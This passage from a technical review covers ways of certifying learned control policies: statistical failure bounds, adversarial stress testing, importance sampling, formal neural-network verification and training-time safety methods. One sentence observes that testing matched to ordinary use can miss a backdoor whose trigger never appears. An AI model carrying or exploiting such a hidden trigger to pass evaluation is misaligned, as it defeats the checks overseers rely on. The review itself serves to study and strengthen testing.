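GS and colleagues keep trials independent by resetting their simulator before every episode and drawing a new starting state and new random noise. Near-copies of a scenario increase the number of trials without adding much evidence. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of driving scenarios in which only four were distinct, while 48 others differed from them only in objects irrelevant to how the vehicle should drive. Repeated runs in one place cause a similar problem, since a robot's record over 1,000 runs in one warehouse is little evidence of how it will perform in the next one.

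The policy has to be final before the tester draws the trials. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) makes this a condition of its statistical bounds, and also keeps the test episodes separate from those used for training and for choosing between models. A policy that developers trained against the test would break this condition. After an update, the tester has to discard the earlier results and run new trials, so a policy that keeps learning during use can never meet the condition.

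The assumption that test conditions match real use is probably the hardest to meet. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises the Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software, for adding up failures from ordinary and critical situations without relating the number of tests of each kind to how often such situations occur on real roads. The resulting failure rate isn't the one passengers would experience. Even tests that matched ordinary use perfectly could miss a backdoor if its trigger never came up.

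### Two applications to learned policies

GS and colleagues applied the Clopper–Pearson bound to policies trained with four algorithms. Two were PPO and TRPO, an older relative of PPO that limits how far each update can change the policy. The others were "Lagrangian" versions of these, which adjust a penalty during training to keep unsafe behaviour below a set limit. The policies controlled three simulated robots: an ant-like walker, a car and a simple point-shaped robot. The researchers tested one policy per algorithm and task, 12 in total, and ran each for 10,000 episodes. An episode counted as a failure if the policy didn't complete the task or exceeded a safety budget. A policy passed if the upper bound on its failure rate, at 90% confidence, was no higher than 5%.

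Only two of the 12 passed. The results for the point-shaped robot show the share of episodes that failed:

| Training algorithm | Task not completed | Safety budget exceeded | Either | Either, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 48% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 79% |
| TRPO | 0% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 38% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 68% |

A tester who looked only at task completion would have preferred PPO and TRPO, which never failed to complete the task but were the least safe. For the last column, GS and colleagues added random noise to the observations and actions, scaled to 10% of each quantity's range. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy had passed the test without noise, but with noise it failed more often than the PPO and TRPO policies. A customer whose sensors were this noisy could not have relied on its certificate for clean conditions.

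The bound also matters when a policy is close to the limit. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy for the car failed in 4.6% of episodes, below the 5% limit, but the upper bound was 5.1%, so GS and colleagues rejected it. They used one seed per algorithm, so these figures describe 12 particular policies and can't be used to rank the algorithms.

A harder problem is to guarantee performance in tasks that the tester never tried. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, assume that tasks come at random from some unknown distribution. For example, each task might be a robot with a different weight. Their method, which they call algorithm-agnostic, has three steps:

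1. The tester draws a sample of tasks and runs the policy many times in each.
2. For each task, the tester calculates a lower bound on the policy's performance. If runs simply succeed or fail, the Clopper–Pearson bound provides it.
3. The tester counts the tasks whose lower bound misses the required level. From this count, the method calculates what share of new tasks the policy will handle at that level, allowing for the possibility that some of the bounds from step 2 are wrong.

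Step 3 applies the reasoning behind the trial-count bound to tasks instead of trials. Suppose the tester draws 200 tasks and somehow knows that the policy meets the requirement in every one. If the policy failed the requirement in a fraction ε of all tasks, the chance of drawing 200 tasks in which it succeeds would be (1 − ε)²⁰⁰, which drops to 1% at ε = 0.023. The highest success rate on new tasks that the tester could guarantee with 99% confidence is thus 97.7%. More runs on the same 200 tasks could not raise this limit.

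Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on a grid world with slippery bridges, using 200 tasks and 1,000 runs per task, and on three simulated robot environments. The guarantees held in every case and were close to the true performance, as estimated from ten million runs per environment. In the grid world, they also compared the method with an earlier one that builds a finite model of the environment from the same data. On a larger grid, the guarantees from the model became much weaker, while those calculated directly from the runs stayed about as close to the true values as before. This is good evidence for testing without a model when the model would have to come from data.

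The experiments give less support to the claim that the method suits any training algorithm. The grid-world policies followed fixed routes and PPO trained the rest, so the claim depends on the mathematics, as it does for Gross and Spieker's method. The guarantee also covers only tasks from the same distribution as the sample. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the move from a simulator to the real world for future work.

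### Searching for failures with adaptive stress testing

When failures are rare, nearly all random trials are uneventful. *Adaptive stress testing* replaces them with a search in which a second learning agent, the adversary, tries to make the policy fail. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, set it up as follows:

1. The tester decides which disturbances the adversary controls, such as sensor errors or the movements of a pedestrian, and specifies how probable each disturbance is.
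2. The policy under test stays fixed and becomes part of the environment in a second MDP. The actions in this MDP are the disturbances.
3. At each step, the adversary picks a disturbance a. The simulator applies it, lets the policy respond, and returns the disturbance's probability and whether a failure has occurred.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the adversary on a reward that favours likely failures.

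In Warner and colleagues' version, the adversary receives

- log p(a) at each step before the run ends, where p(a) is the probability of the disturbance
- 0 if the run ends in a failure
- −α − c·d if the run ends without one, where α is a large penalty, d is the closest the truck came to another vehicle, and c sets how much this distance counts.

Logarithms turn products into sums, so the sum of log p(a) over a run is the log probability of the whole sequence of disturbances. Suppose one collision needs three disturbances with probability 0.1 each, and another needs one with probability 0.01 and two with probability 0.5. The sequences have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0025, and their rewards are −6.9 and −6.0. The adversary therefore earns a higher reward for the second collision, although it includes the least likely disturbance. The penalty α should be large enough that even an improbable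 failure earns a higher reward than a run without one. The distance term rewards near misses until the adversary finds its first collision.

The adversary does not need access to the policy's internal workings. In one of Koren and colleagues' examples, a network trained with TRPO balances a pole on a moving cart, and the adversary applies small extra forces to the cart until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its permitted range. Koren and colleagues caution that the method requires accurate models of everyone and everything in the scenario, and that the adversary can end up with a failure that is far from the most likely one.

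Warner and colleagues applied the method to the truck in a simulated scenario where another vehicle merges into its lane. The disturbances were errors in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never collided in 2,000 runs with random errors. By the trial-count bound, this excludes a collision rate above about 0.15% in this scenario, if real sensor errors follow the assumed distribution. After training for 1,000 runs, the adversary caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 further runs.

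This figure measures how often the adversary succeeded and can't be used to estimate how often the truck would crash in traffic. The collisions also tended to follow one pattern and required very unlikely errors. Warner and colleagues also tried another search method, repeatedly training a generative model on the errors that brought the vehicles closest together. It found only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied, and the errors that caused them were far more likely. In four of the nine, the truck could no longer have braked in time. They attribute the other five to the planner. They did not examine whether any of the collisions would happen outside the simulator.

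### Why a failed search proves nothing

The trial-count bound doesn't apply to 300 unsuccessful attempts by an adversary, because the adversary chooses its disturbances based on earlier attempts rather than drawing them as often as they occur in use. The attempts may also fail because the adversary is poor, so they aren't necessarily stronger evidence than 300 ordinary trials. When Warner and colleagues tuned their adversary, raising its learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut the share of runs with a collision from 96% to 3%, with the same truck and scenario. With a slightly safer truck, a tester who had picked the higher learning rate might have found no collisions.

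A successful search doesn't provide a failure rate either, since one collision proves only that the rate is above zero. Koren and colleagues argue that the most likely failure is informative about the rest because no other failure is more likely. This is true only if the adversary has found the most likely one, and even then many less likely failures could add up to a large total.

### Estimating the probability of rare failures

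*Importance sampling* combines a search's focus on dangerous conditions with an estimate of how often failures occur in use. The tester runs the policy under conditions x drawn from a distribution q, which makes dangerous conditions more common than the real distribution p does. Each failure then counts with a weight that corrects for this:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

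where N is the number of runs, and f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The correction works because q cancels. On average, a condition x contributes q(x) · p(x)/q(x) · f(x), which equals p(x) f(x), its contribution to the true failure rate.

Suppose a car meets ice on one trip in 1,000, fails on 20% of icy trips, and never fails otherwise. Its true failure rate is 0.0002, and ordinary testing would need 5,000 trips on average to see one failure. If the tester puts ice on half the trips, each icy trip has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. A thousand trips would produce about 100 failures, and the estimated failure rate would be 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002.

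The method depends on choosing q well. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) notes that it can fail when q doesn't cover the conditions that matter. If the car also failed in fog and the tester never simulated fog, the estimate would be too low, and the tester couldn't detect the error from the data. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, protect against this by drawing a fixed share of the runs from p. If that share is 85%, no weight can exceed 1/0.85, or about 1.18, so a single odd run cannot dominate the estimate.

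Weighted failures no longer follow the binomial formula, so the Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply to them. Dietrich and colleagues derive a replacement that depends on how much the weighted results vary. They tested it on a simulated drone with a conventional controller, where the true failure rate was about 1.37%. After a million runs, their upper bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary trials. The improvement is small, but failures were common enough for ordinary trials to find thousands. If the tester sees no failures in N runs, the new bound is worse. At 95% confidence it is at least 8.6/N, while ordinary trials give about 3/N.

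Policies that make many decisions in a row are even harder to test. If the tester changes the distribution at every step, the weight of a run is the product of the weights at each step, as in the estimator in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. Over 100 steps, a weight of 1.1 per step multiplies to about 13,800, and a weight of 0.9 to less than 0.00003. A few runs can then determine almost the whole estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, addressed this by choosing disturbances based on the current state. On four systems, their estimates were more accurate than those from ordinary trials or earlier forms of importance sampling.

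An alternative is *subset simulation*, which splits a rare failure into a chain of more common events. A tester might estimate how often two cars come within ten metres of each other, how often those cases lead to a gap of less than five metres, and so on down to a collision. Six stages with a probability of 0.1 each give a collision probability of one in a million, but the tester never estimates anything rarer than one in ten. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving tests carried out with people from industry, practitioners reported that they already use similar techniques and named the large number of variables in a traffic scenario as a key limitation.

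## The case for analysing the policy's network

A laser sensor can return any distance within its range, so a robot with seven of them can receive infinitely many inputs. Test runs cover only some of these, and a model checker that visits states one at a time can't list them all. A verifier with access to the weights can treat the policy's network as an explicit formula and prove a statement about every input in a region at once. Supporters of this approach conclude that a guarantee over continuous inputs requires the weights.

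Like Amir and colleagues' verifier, methods of this kind work regardless of the training algorithm, but they depend on the network's architecture because they must model how each type of layer computes its output.

### What queries leave open

Many neural networks apply ReLU in each neuron, where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) is therefore a very small network. A tester queries it at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and no output exceeds 0.5. Every x between 0 and 1 lies within 0.1 of a query. If the tester also knows that f never changes faster than x does, the tester can conclude that f doesn't exceed 0.6 anywhere in this range.

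The outputs alone don't reveal this limit on the rate of change. Without it, f could have a narrow spike between two queries. A guarantee therefore doesn't strictly require the weights, since a checker could also use reliable information about how f behaves between queries. In practice, that information usually comes from the weights.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if the range it found contains no violation. It solved 157 of 186 queries about aircraft collision avoidance without an error, but two of its answers to 21 queries about image generators were wrong. Its developer describes its "holds" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

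### Queries and constraint solving

In Amir and colleagues' formulation, a verification query checks whether any input x in a set X gives an output f(x) in a forbidden set Y. According to Marzari and colleagues, X is typically a neighbourhood around one state, which allows for sensor noise. If the policy takes the action with the highest output, Y is defined by comparing outputs. For example, Y might contain every case in which the output for "forward" is higher than those for "left" and "right".

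For the small network above, let X be the range from 0 to 1 and let the property be f(x) ≤ 0.6. The forbidden outputs are then all numbers above 0.6.

A *constraint solver* such as Marabou turns the network and the forbidden outputs into equations and inequalities, then looks for an input that satisfies them all. Every ReLU neuron has two cases: it either passes its input on or outputs 0. Once the solver has fixed the case for each neuron, only linear constraints remain, and these are easy to solve. Here ReLU(x) = x for every x in the range, so only ReLU(x − 0.5) needs two cases:

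- If x ≤ 0.5, then ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0 and f(x) = x. A violation would require x > 0.6, which is impossible.
- If x ≥ 0.5, then f(x) = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which is never above 0.6.

Neither case has a solution, so the property holds. If the limit had been 0.4, the solver could have returned x = 0.45 as a counterexample.

Marzari and colleagues classify Marabou as sound and complete, but the number of cases can double with every neuron. Amir and colleagues' robot policies have only 32 hidden neurons, which allow about 4.3 billion cases, so a solver has to rule out many at a time.

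### Bound propagation and splitting

*Bound propagation* takes a range of inputs and computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every possible output. The simplest version stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most 1 and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least 0, so f(x) is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is too loose to prove the property, but it doesn't disprove it either, because f(x) never reaches 1. ReLU(x) is 1 only at x = 1, where ReLU(x − 0.5) is 0.5.

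The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the input range. On [0, 0.5], ReLU(x) is at most 0.5, so f(x) is at most 0.5 and this half is finished. On [0.5, 1] the bound is still 1, so the verifier splits this half into five pieces:

| Piece | Highest ReLU(x) | Lowest ReLU(x − 0.5) | Bound on f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
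| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Together, the pieces prove that f(x) ≤ 0.6 on the whole range.

In the upper half, a piece of width w gives a bound of 0.5 + w. Proving f(x) ≤ 0.51 would take 50 pieces, and no number of pieces would prove f(x) ≤ 0.5, which the constraint solver's two cases prove immediately. The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each of the robot's nine inputs into ten parts would create a billion pieces, so verifiers split further only where the bounds are inconclusive, a strategy called *branch and bound*.

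Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, bounds each neuron with linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. ReLU(z) is never less than z, so ReLU(x − 0.5) ≥ x − 0.5, and therefore f(x) ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. This proves the property without splitting. ReLU(z) is also never less than αz for any slope α between 0 and 1, but a poor slope gives a loose bound. With α = 0, the bound on f goes back to 1. α,β-CROWN optimises its bounds by gradient ascent. If they are still too loose, it can split on whether a neuron is active, as a constraint solver does.

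Queries that compare actions can require splitting the input region even when the range for each output is exact. Suppose a policy's outputs are x for "forward" and x + 0.1 for "left", with x between 0 and 1. "Left" always has the higher output, but the ranges [0, 1] and [0.1, 1.1] overlap, so they don't prove it. If the interval for x is split into pieces narrower than 0.1, the two output ranges no longer overlap on any piece. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) uses repeated splitting to check policies.

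Corsi and colleagues also measured how inaccurate computed bounds can be. On one large input region, the range of a network's output was about 0.0091 wide, estimated from ten million samples. Neurify, a verifier that uses interval analysis, computed a width of 11, more than a thousand times too large. Corsi and colleagues' own method, which samples 20 inputs, gave 0.0063. An overestimate makes the verifier split the region further, but an underestimate can hide a violation, so they offer their method as a fast way to compare policies rather than as proof.

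### Why no known verifier is fast on every network

Deciding whether a ReLU network violates a property is NP-hard, a result Marzari and colleagues credit to Katz and others in 2017. A method that was fast on every such network could therefore also quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast method.

In one of the competition's benchmarks, finding a violation is the same as solving a logical formula, which means finding true or false values for the variables that make the whole formula true. Edoardo Manino, who proposed the benchmark, converts each formula into a ReLU network with one input per variable. If every input is 0 or 1, one output reaches 1 only when the formula is true. Another output is positive whenever an input lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the query excludes such inputs.

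NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many individual queries are easy. Four tools solved all 100 of this benchmark's queries, which have up to 100 variables.

Computing the exact set of unsafe inputs is harder still. Marzari and colleagues describe it as #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because the count also answers that question.

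Verification time depends on both the function a network computes and how the network computes it. Relusplitter, another source of competition queries, rewrites networks so that their outputs stay the same but the verifier must consider both cases for more of their neurons. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 queries, while n2v solved 33. As in model checking, training can also affect verification time, because some methods aim to produce networks that are easier to verify.

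### What current verifiers can do

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks. The competition grew in 2026, when 13 tools competed on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the queries, or 94%. As in 2025, the best tools combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound. Marabou did not take part in 2026.

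| Benchmark | Networks | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 300 neurons each | 186 | 186 |
| VGGNet16, image classification | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 |
| Classifiers trained to be robust, mostly hard queries | Convolutional networks | 60 | 38 |
| Small vision transformers | Up to 76,000 parameters | 200 | 123 |

ACAS Xu is the closest of these to a learned policy. Its 45 networks take five numbers about two aircraft as input and output a turn advisory. Some of the verification queries on these networks originally took days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 of them with a time limit of 116 seconds per query.

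The VGGNet16 results show that a network with millions of parameters can sometimes be analysed formally, contrary to the general view in the 2020 survey of black-box validation. But those results concern small changes to individual images. Similarly, a proof about small changes around one state of a robot covers only the states close to it.

The tools also made mistakes, which can happen even when the method a tool implements is sound. Ladner and colleagues counted at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94 and Agate had 955. Agate's developer attributes its total partly to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool.

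These counts probably miss some errors. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a wrong "holds" verdict can go unnoticed. One benchmark addresses this by hiding known counterexamples in its networks, and the organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that other software can check.

Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers work with exact real numbers while a computer rounds the result of each operation. In the ReLU example, the bound equals the limit of 0.6, so a tiny rounding error could change the verdict. Using slightly narrower pieces would reduce this risk.

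### Finding all the unsafe inputs

A single counterexample shows that a policy is unsafe but not how widespread the problem is. Marzari and colleagues therefore treat finding every input in X that leads to a forbidden output as a separate type of verification, called enumeration. Developers can use the result to collect more training data in unsafe regions or to override the policy there.

The survey compares four methods on VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task:

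| Method | Share of unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

The probabilistic method RF-ProVe was about 21,000 times faster than exact enumeration, but it missed 9.5% of the unsafe region. This may be acceptable for finding where to retrain a policy, but certifying the remaining inputs as safe requires a region that is certain to contain every unsafe input. Some methods compute such a region, but they scale poorly to large policies.

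The advantage of the probabilistic methods varies by task. On Dubin's rejoin, a harder flight task, RF-ProVe found 90% of the unsafe region in 66 seconds, while PREMAP found 79% in 656 seconds. On CartPole, where a policy balances a pole on a cart, ε-ProVe took 2 seconds and RF-ProVe took 4.5 seconds, with similar coverage.

The size of the unsafe region is also different from the probability of failure. Corsi and colleagues measure the share of the input region that violates a property, and point out that a policy doesn't encounter all inputs equally often. A tiny unsafe region on the robot's usual route could therefore cause more failures than a large one made up of sensor readings that never occur.

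### Safe decisions can still lead to a crash

All the queries so far concern a single decision. Consider a vehicle that starts at rest, 10 metres from a wall. At each step, the policy raises or lowers the speed by one metre per step, and the vehicle then moves at the new speed. The safety rule forbids accelerating within two metres of the wall. The policy accelerates whenever the wall is more than two metres away and brakes otherwise, so a verifier would prove that the policy obeys the rule at every distance and speed.

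| Step | Distance before | Decision | New speed | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | Accelerate | 1 | 9 m |
| 2 | 9 m | Accelerate | 2 | 7 m |
| 3 | 7 m | Accelerate | 3 | 4 m |
| 4 | 4 m | Accelerate | 4 | 0 m |

The vehicle hits the wall without breaking the rule. Because it accelerates at step 4, it must travel 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 metres before it can stop, but only four metres are left. A better rule would allow acceleration only if the vehicle could still stop in time, which is the kind of condition that a certificate generalises. Writing such a rule requires knowing how the vehicle moves, and the weights don't contain that information.

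A verifier can also follow the whole trajectory if it has an environment model. It takes a set of starting states, bounds the policy's actions, computes a set that contains all possible next states, and repeats the process from that set. Each overestimate carries over into the next step, so the bounds become looser as the time horizon grows. In their survey's overview table, Marzari and colleagues list only three methods that cover more than one step, and they found no standard benchmarks for comparing such methods.

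### Stochastic policies in continuous environments

Gross and Spieker's chain for a stochastic policy requires discrete states. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to continuous states. They group states into regions and compute an interval for each action's probability within each region. The result is an interval MDP, whose transitions have ranges of probabilities instead of exact values.

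For example, suppose that a policy accelerates with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 in region A, and between 0.2 and 0.4 in region B. Accelerating in A takes the vehicle to B, accelerating in B causes a crash, and braking is always safe. The probability that a vehicle starting in A crashes within two steps is then at most 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. This bound proves that the policy meets a limit of 0.15, but does not show whether it meets a limit of 0.1, because the riskiest states in A may not lead to the riskiest states in B.

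Bacci and Parker's method works as follows:

1. It encodes the two cases of every ReLU neuron as a variable that is 0 or 1, and uses an optimiser to find the lowest and highest score that the network can give each action in a region.
2. It converts these scores into probabilities. An action's highest probability comes from combining its own highest score with the lowest scores of the other actions.
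3. If the interval for any action is too wide, it splits the region. To choose where, it samples 1,000 states. A poor sample can't make the result unsound, because the method recomputes the bounds for every new region.
4. It computes which regions each action can lead to, and repeats the process up to a fixed number of steps.
5. It finds the highest failure probability that the intervals allow.

Bacci and Parker prove that the policy's true failure probability never exceeds this value. Their proof makes no assumption about how the policy works internally, so the framework could cover other kinds of policy. Step 1 of their method, however, needs the weights of a ReLU network.

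They tested the method on three tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. In the first, the policy must keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. The upper bound on the probability that the ball stops was 0.63 when the regions were rectangles and 0 when they were octagons. The ball never stopped in either case, so the 0.63 was entirely due to the coarse analysis. For a car following another over seven steps, the upper bound on the collision probability ranged from 0.031 to 0.62 depending on the settings, and the lowest bound took two and a half hours to compute. For a pendulum over six steps, the bound was 0.057. These were typically the longest horizons the method could check within three hours.

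A high bound doesn't show that a policy is dangerous, and a developer who used these bounds to rank policies might only be ranking them by how easy they are to analyse. The experiments used only policies trained with PPO, so they don't cover other training algorithms.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent policy keeps its memory in a *hidden state*, so the verifier has to check every hidden state that could occur. Suppose the hidden state contains two numbers, the estimated probabilities that an exit is on the left or on the right, which always add up to 1. If the verifier allows any value from 0 to 1 for each number independently, it includes the impossible case where both are 1. A policy that fails only in that case would be safe, but the verifier could not prove it.

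Marzari and colleagues write that most existing methods analyse only a fixed number of steps, so they don't capture everything the policy might remember. Finding exactly which hidden states are both possible and unsafe is at least as hard as the corresponding problem for networks without memory, which is #P-hard.

Transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, raise a different difficulty because they use operations such as softmax, which don't break down into linear cases as ReLU does, and because they can read histories of varying length. In the survey's overview table, the method for transformers is the only one rated as not ready for use on reinforcement learning policies.

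The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. α,β-CROWN still solved only 123 of the 200 queries. The organisers credited another tool, ACT, with all 200, but the designers had removed images for which an attack could find a counterexample. A tool that returned "holds" for every query could therefore have received the same score.

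## The case for including the training process in the evidence

Many policies cannot be checked exactly because the network is too large, the policy has memory, or nobody has a model of the environment. A checker then has to work with incomplete evidence, which the training record can supplement. Supporters of including this record argue that developers should pursue safety during training, that earlier versions of a policy show where the final one is likely to fail, that training can make a test less informative, and that certification bodies already ask how developers built a system.

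### Pursuing safety during training

A check after training can find a fault but can't remove it. Ten of the 12 policies that GS and colleagues tested failed. A developer whose policy fails has to train again without knowing whether the next one will be better. A training algorithm designed to produce safe policies might avoid some of these failures.

*Constrained reinforcement learning* gives the agent a cost as well as a reward after each action. The cost might be 1 if the agent has entered an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then tries to

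maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where E is the average over runs, rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and d is a limit set by the developer.

The Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO train the policy on the reward minus μ times the cost, and regularly update the penalty μ with a rule such as

μ ← max(0, μ + η(Ĉ − d)),

where Ĉ is the average cost in recent runs and η is a step size. The penalty grows while the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks once the cost falls below it. The developer chooses an acceptable level of cost and doesn't have to guess how many points a collision should lose.

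A policy that meets the limit can still be dangerous. Suppose the cost is 1 for every step that a robot spends too close to a person, and the limit is an average of 1 per run. A policy can meet this limit by spending one step too close in every run, or by spending 100 steps too close in one run out of 100.

A better choice of cost solves this particular problem. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run, the expected cost without discounting equals the probability of a crash. With discounting, later crashes count for less. If γ = 0.99, a crash at step 200 adds only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.134, to the cost. A policy that crashes at that step in 7% of runs would have an expected cost of about 0.0094, which is within a limit of 0.01.

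Even with the right cost, the algorithm relies on Ĉ, an estimate from a sample of runs, and training may stop before the policy settles below the limit. GS and colleagues' Lagrangian policies for the point-shaped robot still exceeded the safety budget in about 2% of episodes, though much less often than ordinary PPO and TRPO policies did.

Constraints can also hinder exploration so much that an agent fails to learn safe behaviour in complex environments, according to Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CROP, builds a safety check into training instead. After a robot makes an unsafe move, CROP does the following:

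1. It takes the sensor readings from just before the move and forms a small range next to each reading.
2. It creates a rule that the policy must not choose the same action when the readings fall within these ranges.
3. It merges the new rule with any similar one from the same episode.
4. It samples points within the ranges and calculates how often the policy would choose the forbidden action.
5. It uses this share as a penalty on the reward.

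The rules come from the robot's own mistakes, so they can cover dangers that a developer didn't think to write down. Earlier studies of this kind used only three to five handwritten rules. In simulated navigation tasks, with ten training runs per method, the researchers report higher rewards and fewer violations with CROP than with earlier approaches. They also analysed the trained policies with a formal verifier, which would have been too slow to run during training.

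CROP shows that a training record can improve later verification by supplying properties to check. A verifier can only prove the properties it is given, and a log of collisions during training can help identify missing ones.

### Using earlier versions to find rare failures

An agent early in training usually fails much more often than the finished one. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used these early failures to search for rare failures of the final agent. They tested agents trained to drive a simulated car without hitting a wall, and agents trained to keep a simulated humanoid standing. The median humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the agent's entire training of fewer than 300,000.

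Their method has four steps:

1. During training, the developer records each episode's starting condition x, whether the agent failed, and a description θ of the agent at that time. The description includes how far training had progressed and, for some algorithms, how much randomness the agent was using to explore.
2. A second network learns to predict the probability of failure from x and θ.
3. The tester sets θ to describe the final agent, which gives a predicted risk f(x) for every starting condition.
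4. The tester draws many starting conditions at random, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as the median over five agents for each task.

| Task | Random testing | Repeating starts that failed in training | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | Few usable starts | 5 |
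| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, using the predictor reduced the expected time to find a failure from 77 hours to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures during training was much less reliable. One humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those conditions but still fell when started from others, so this simpler search would never have found a failure.

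The predictor can also make importance sampling more efficient. If p(x) is the usual distribution of starting conditions, Uesato and colleagues prove that the best distribution to test from is proportional to p(x)√f(x), provided that the predictor f is accurate. Suppose two starting positions are equally common, and the agent fails from the first with probability 0.04 and from the second with probability 0.0001. The first is 400 times as risky, but the tester should use it only 20 times as often. Each run's outcome is partly random, so the tester still needs a fair number of runs from the safer position.

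This method needed 750 driving episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the method needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000. The researchers also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The predictor helped the researchers choose a version more than three times as reliable.

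The method depends on the final agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the agent always fails from one starting condition in 1,000, but no earlier version did, so the predictor gives these conditions a risk of one in a million. If it gives all others a risk of 1%, the formula would select the dangerous conditions in only one run out of 100,000. In 15,000 runs, a tester would have an 86% chance of missing them completely, while random testing would include about 15 runs from them. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the procedure, but most testers would get one that is much too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

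The training record is most useful when failures come without warning. Warner and colleagues didn't need earlier versions of the truck's planner, because they could guide their search towards collisions by measuring how close the truck came to other vehicles. Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether the agent failed, which can't guide a search until it finds the first failure.

This use of the training record still doesn't depend on the training algorithm. The driving agents and the humanoid agents were trained with different algorithms, and the predictor needs only a log of starting conditions, agent descriptions and failures. It isn't a black-box method, however, because a customer with access only to the final policy could not build the predictor. The records only guide the search, so any failure it finds is a real failure of the final policy, even if the records are wrong.

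Earlier versions of a language model, or *checkpoints*, have other uses too. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from training runs to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where its models train. These tests don't estimate how often the final model fails.

### How training can weaken a test

Developers usually keep some cases out of training so that they can test a model on situations it hasn't seen. These *held-out* cases lose some of their value each time the developer uses the results to decide what to change. If the developer trains on the cases directly, they are no longer held out.

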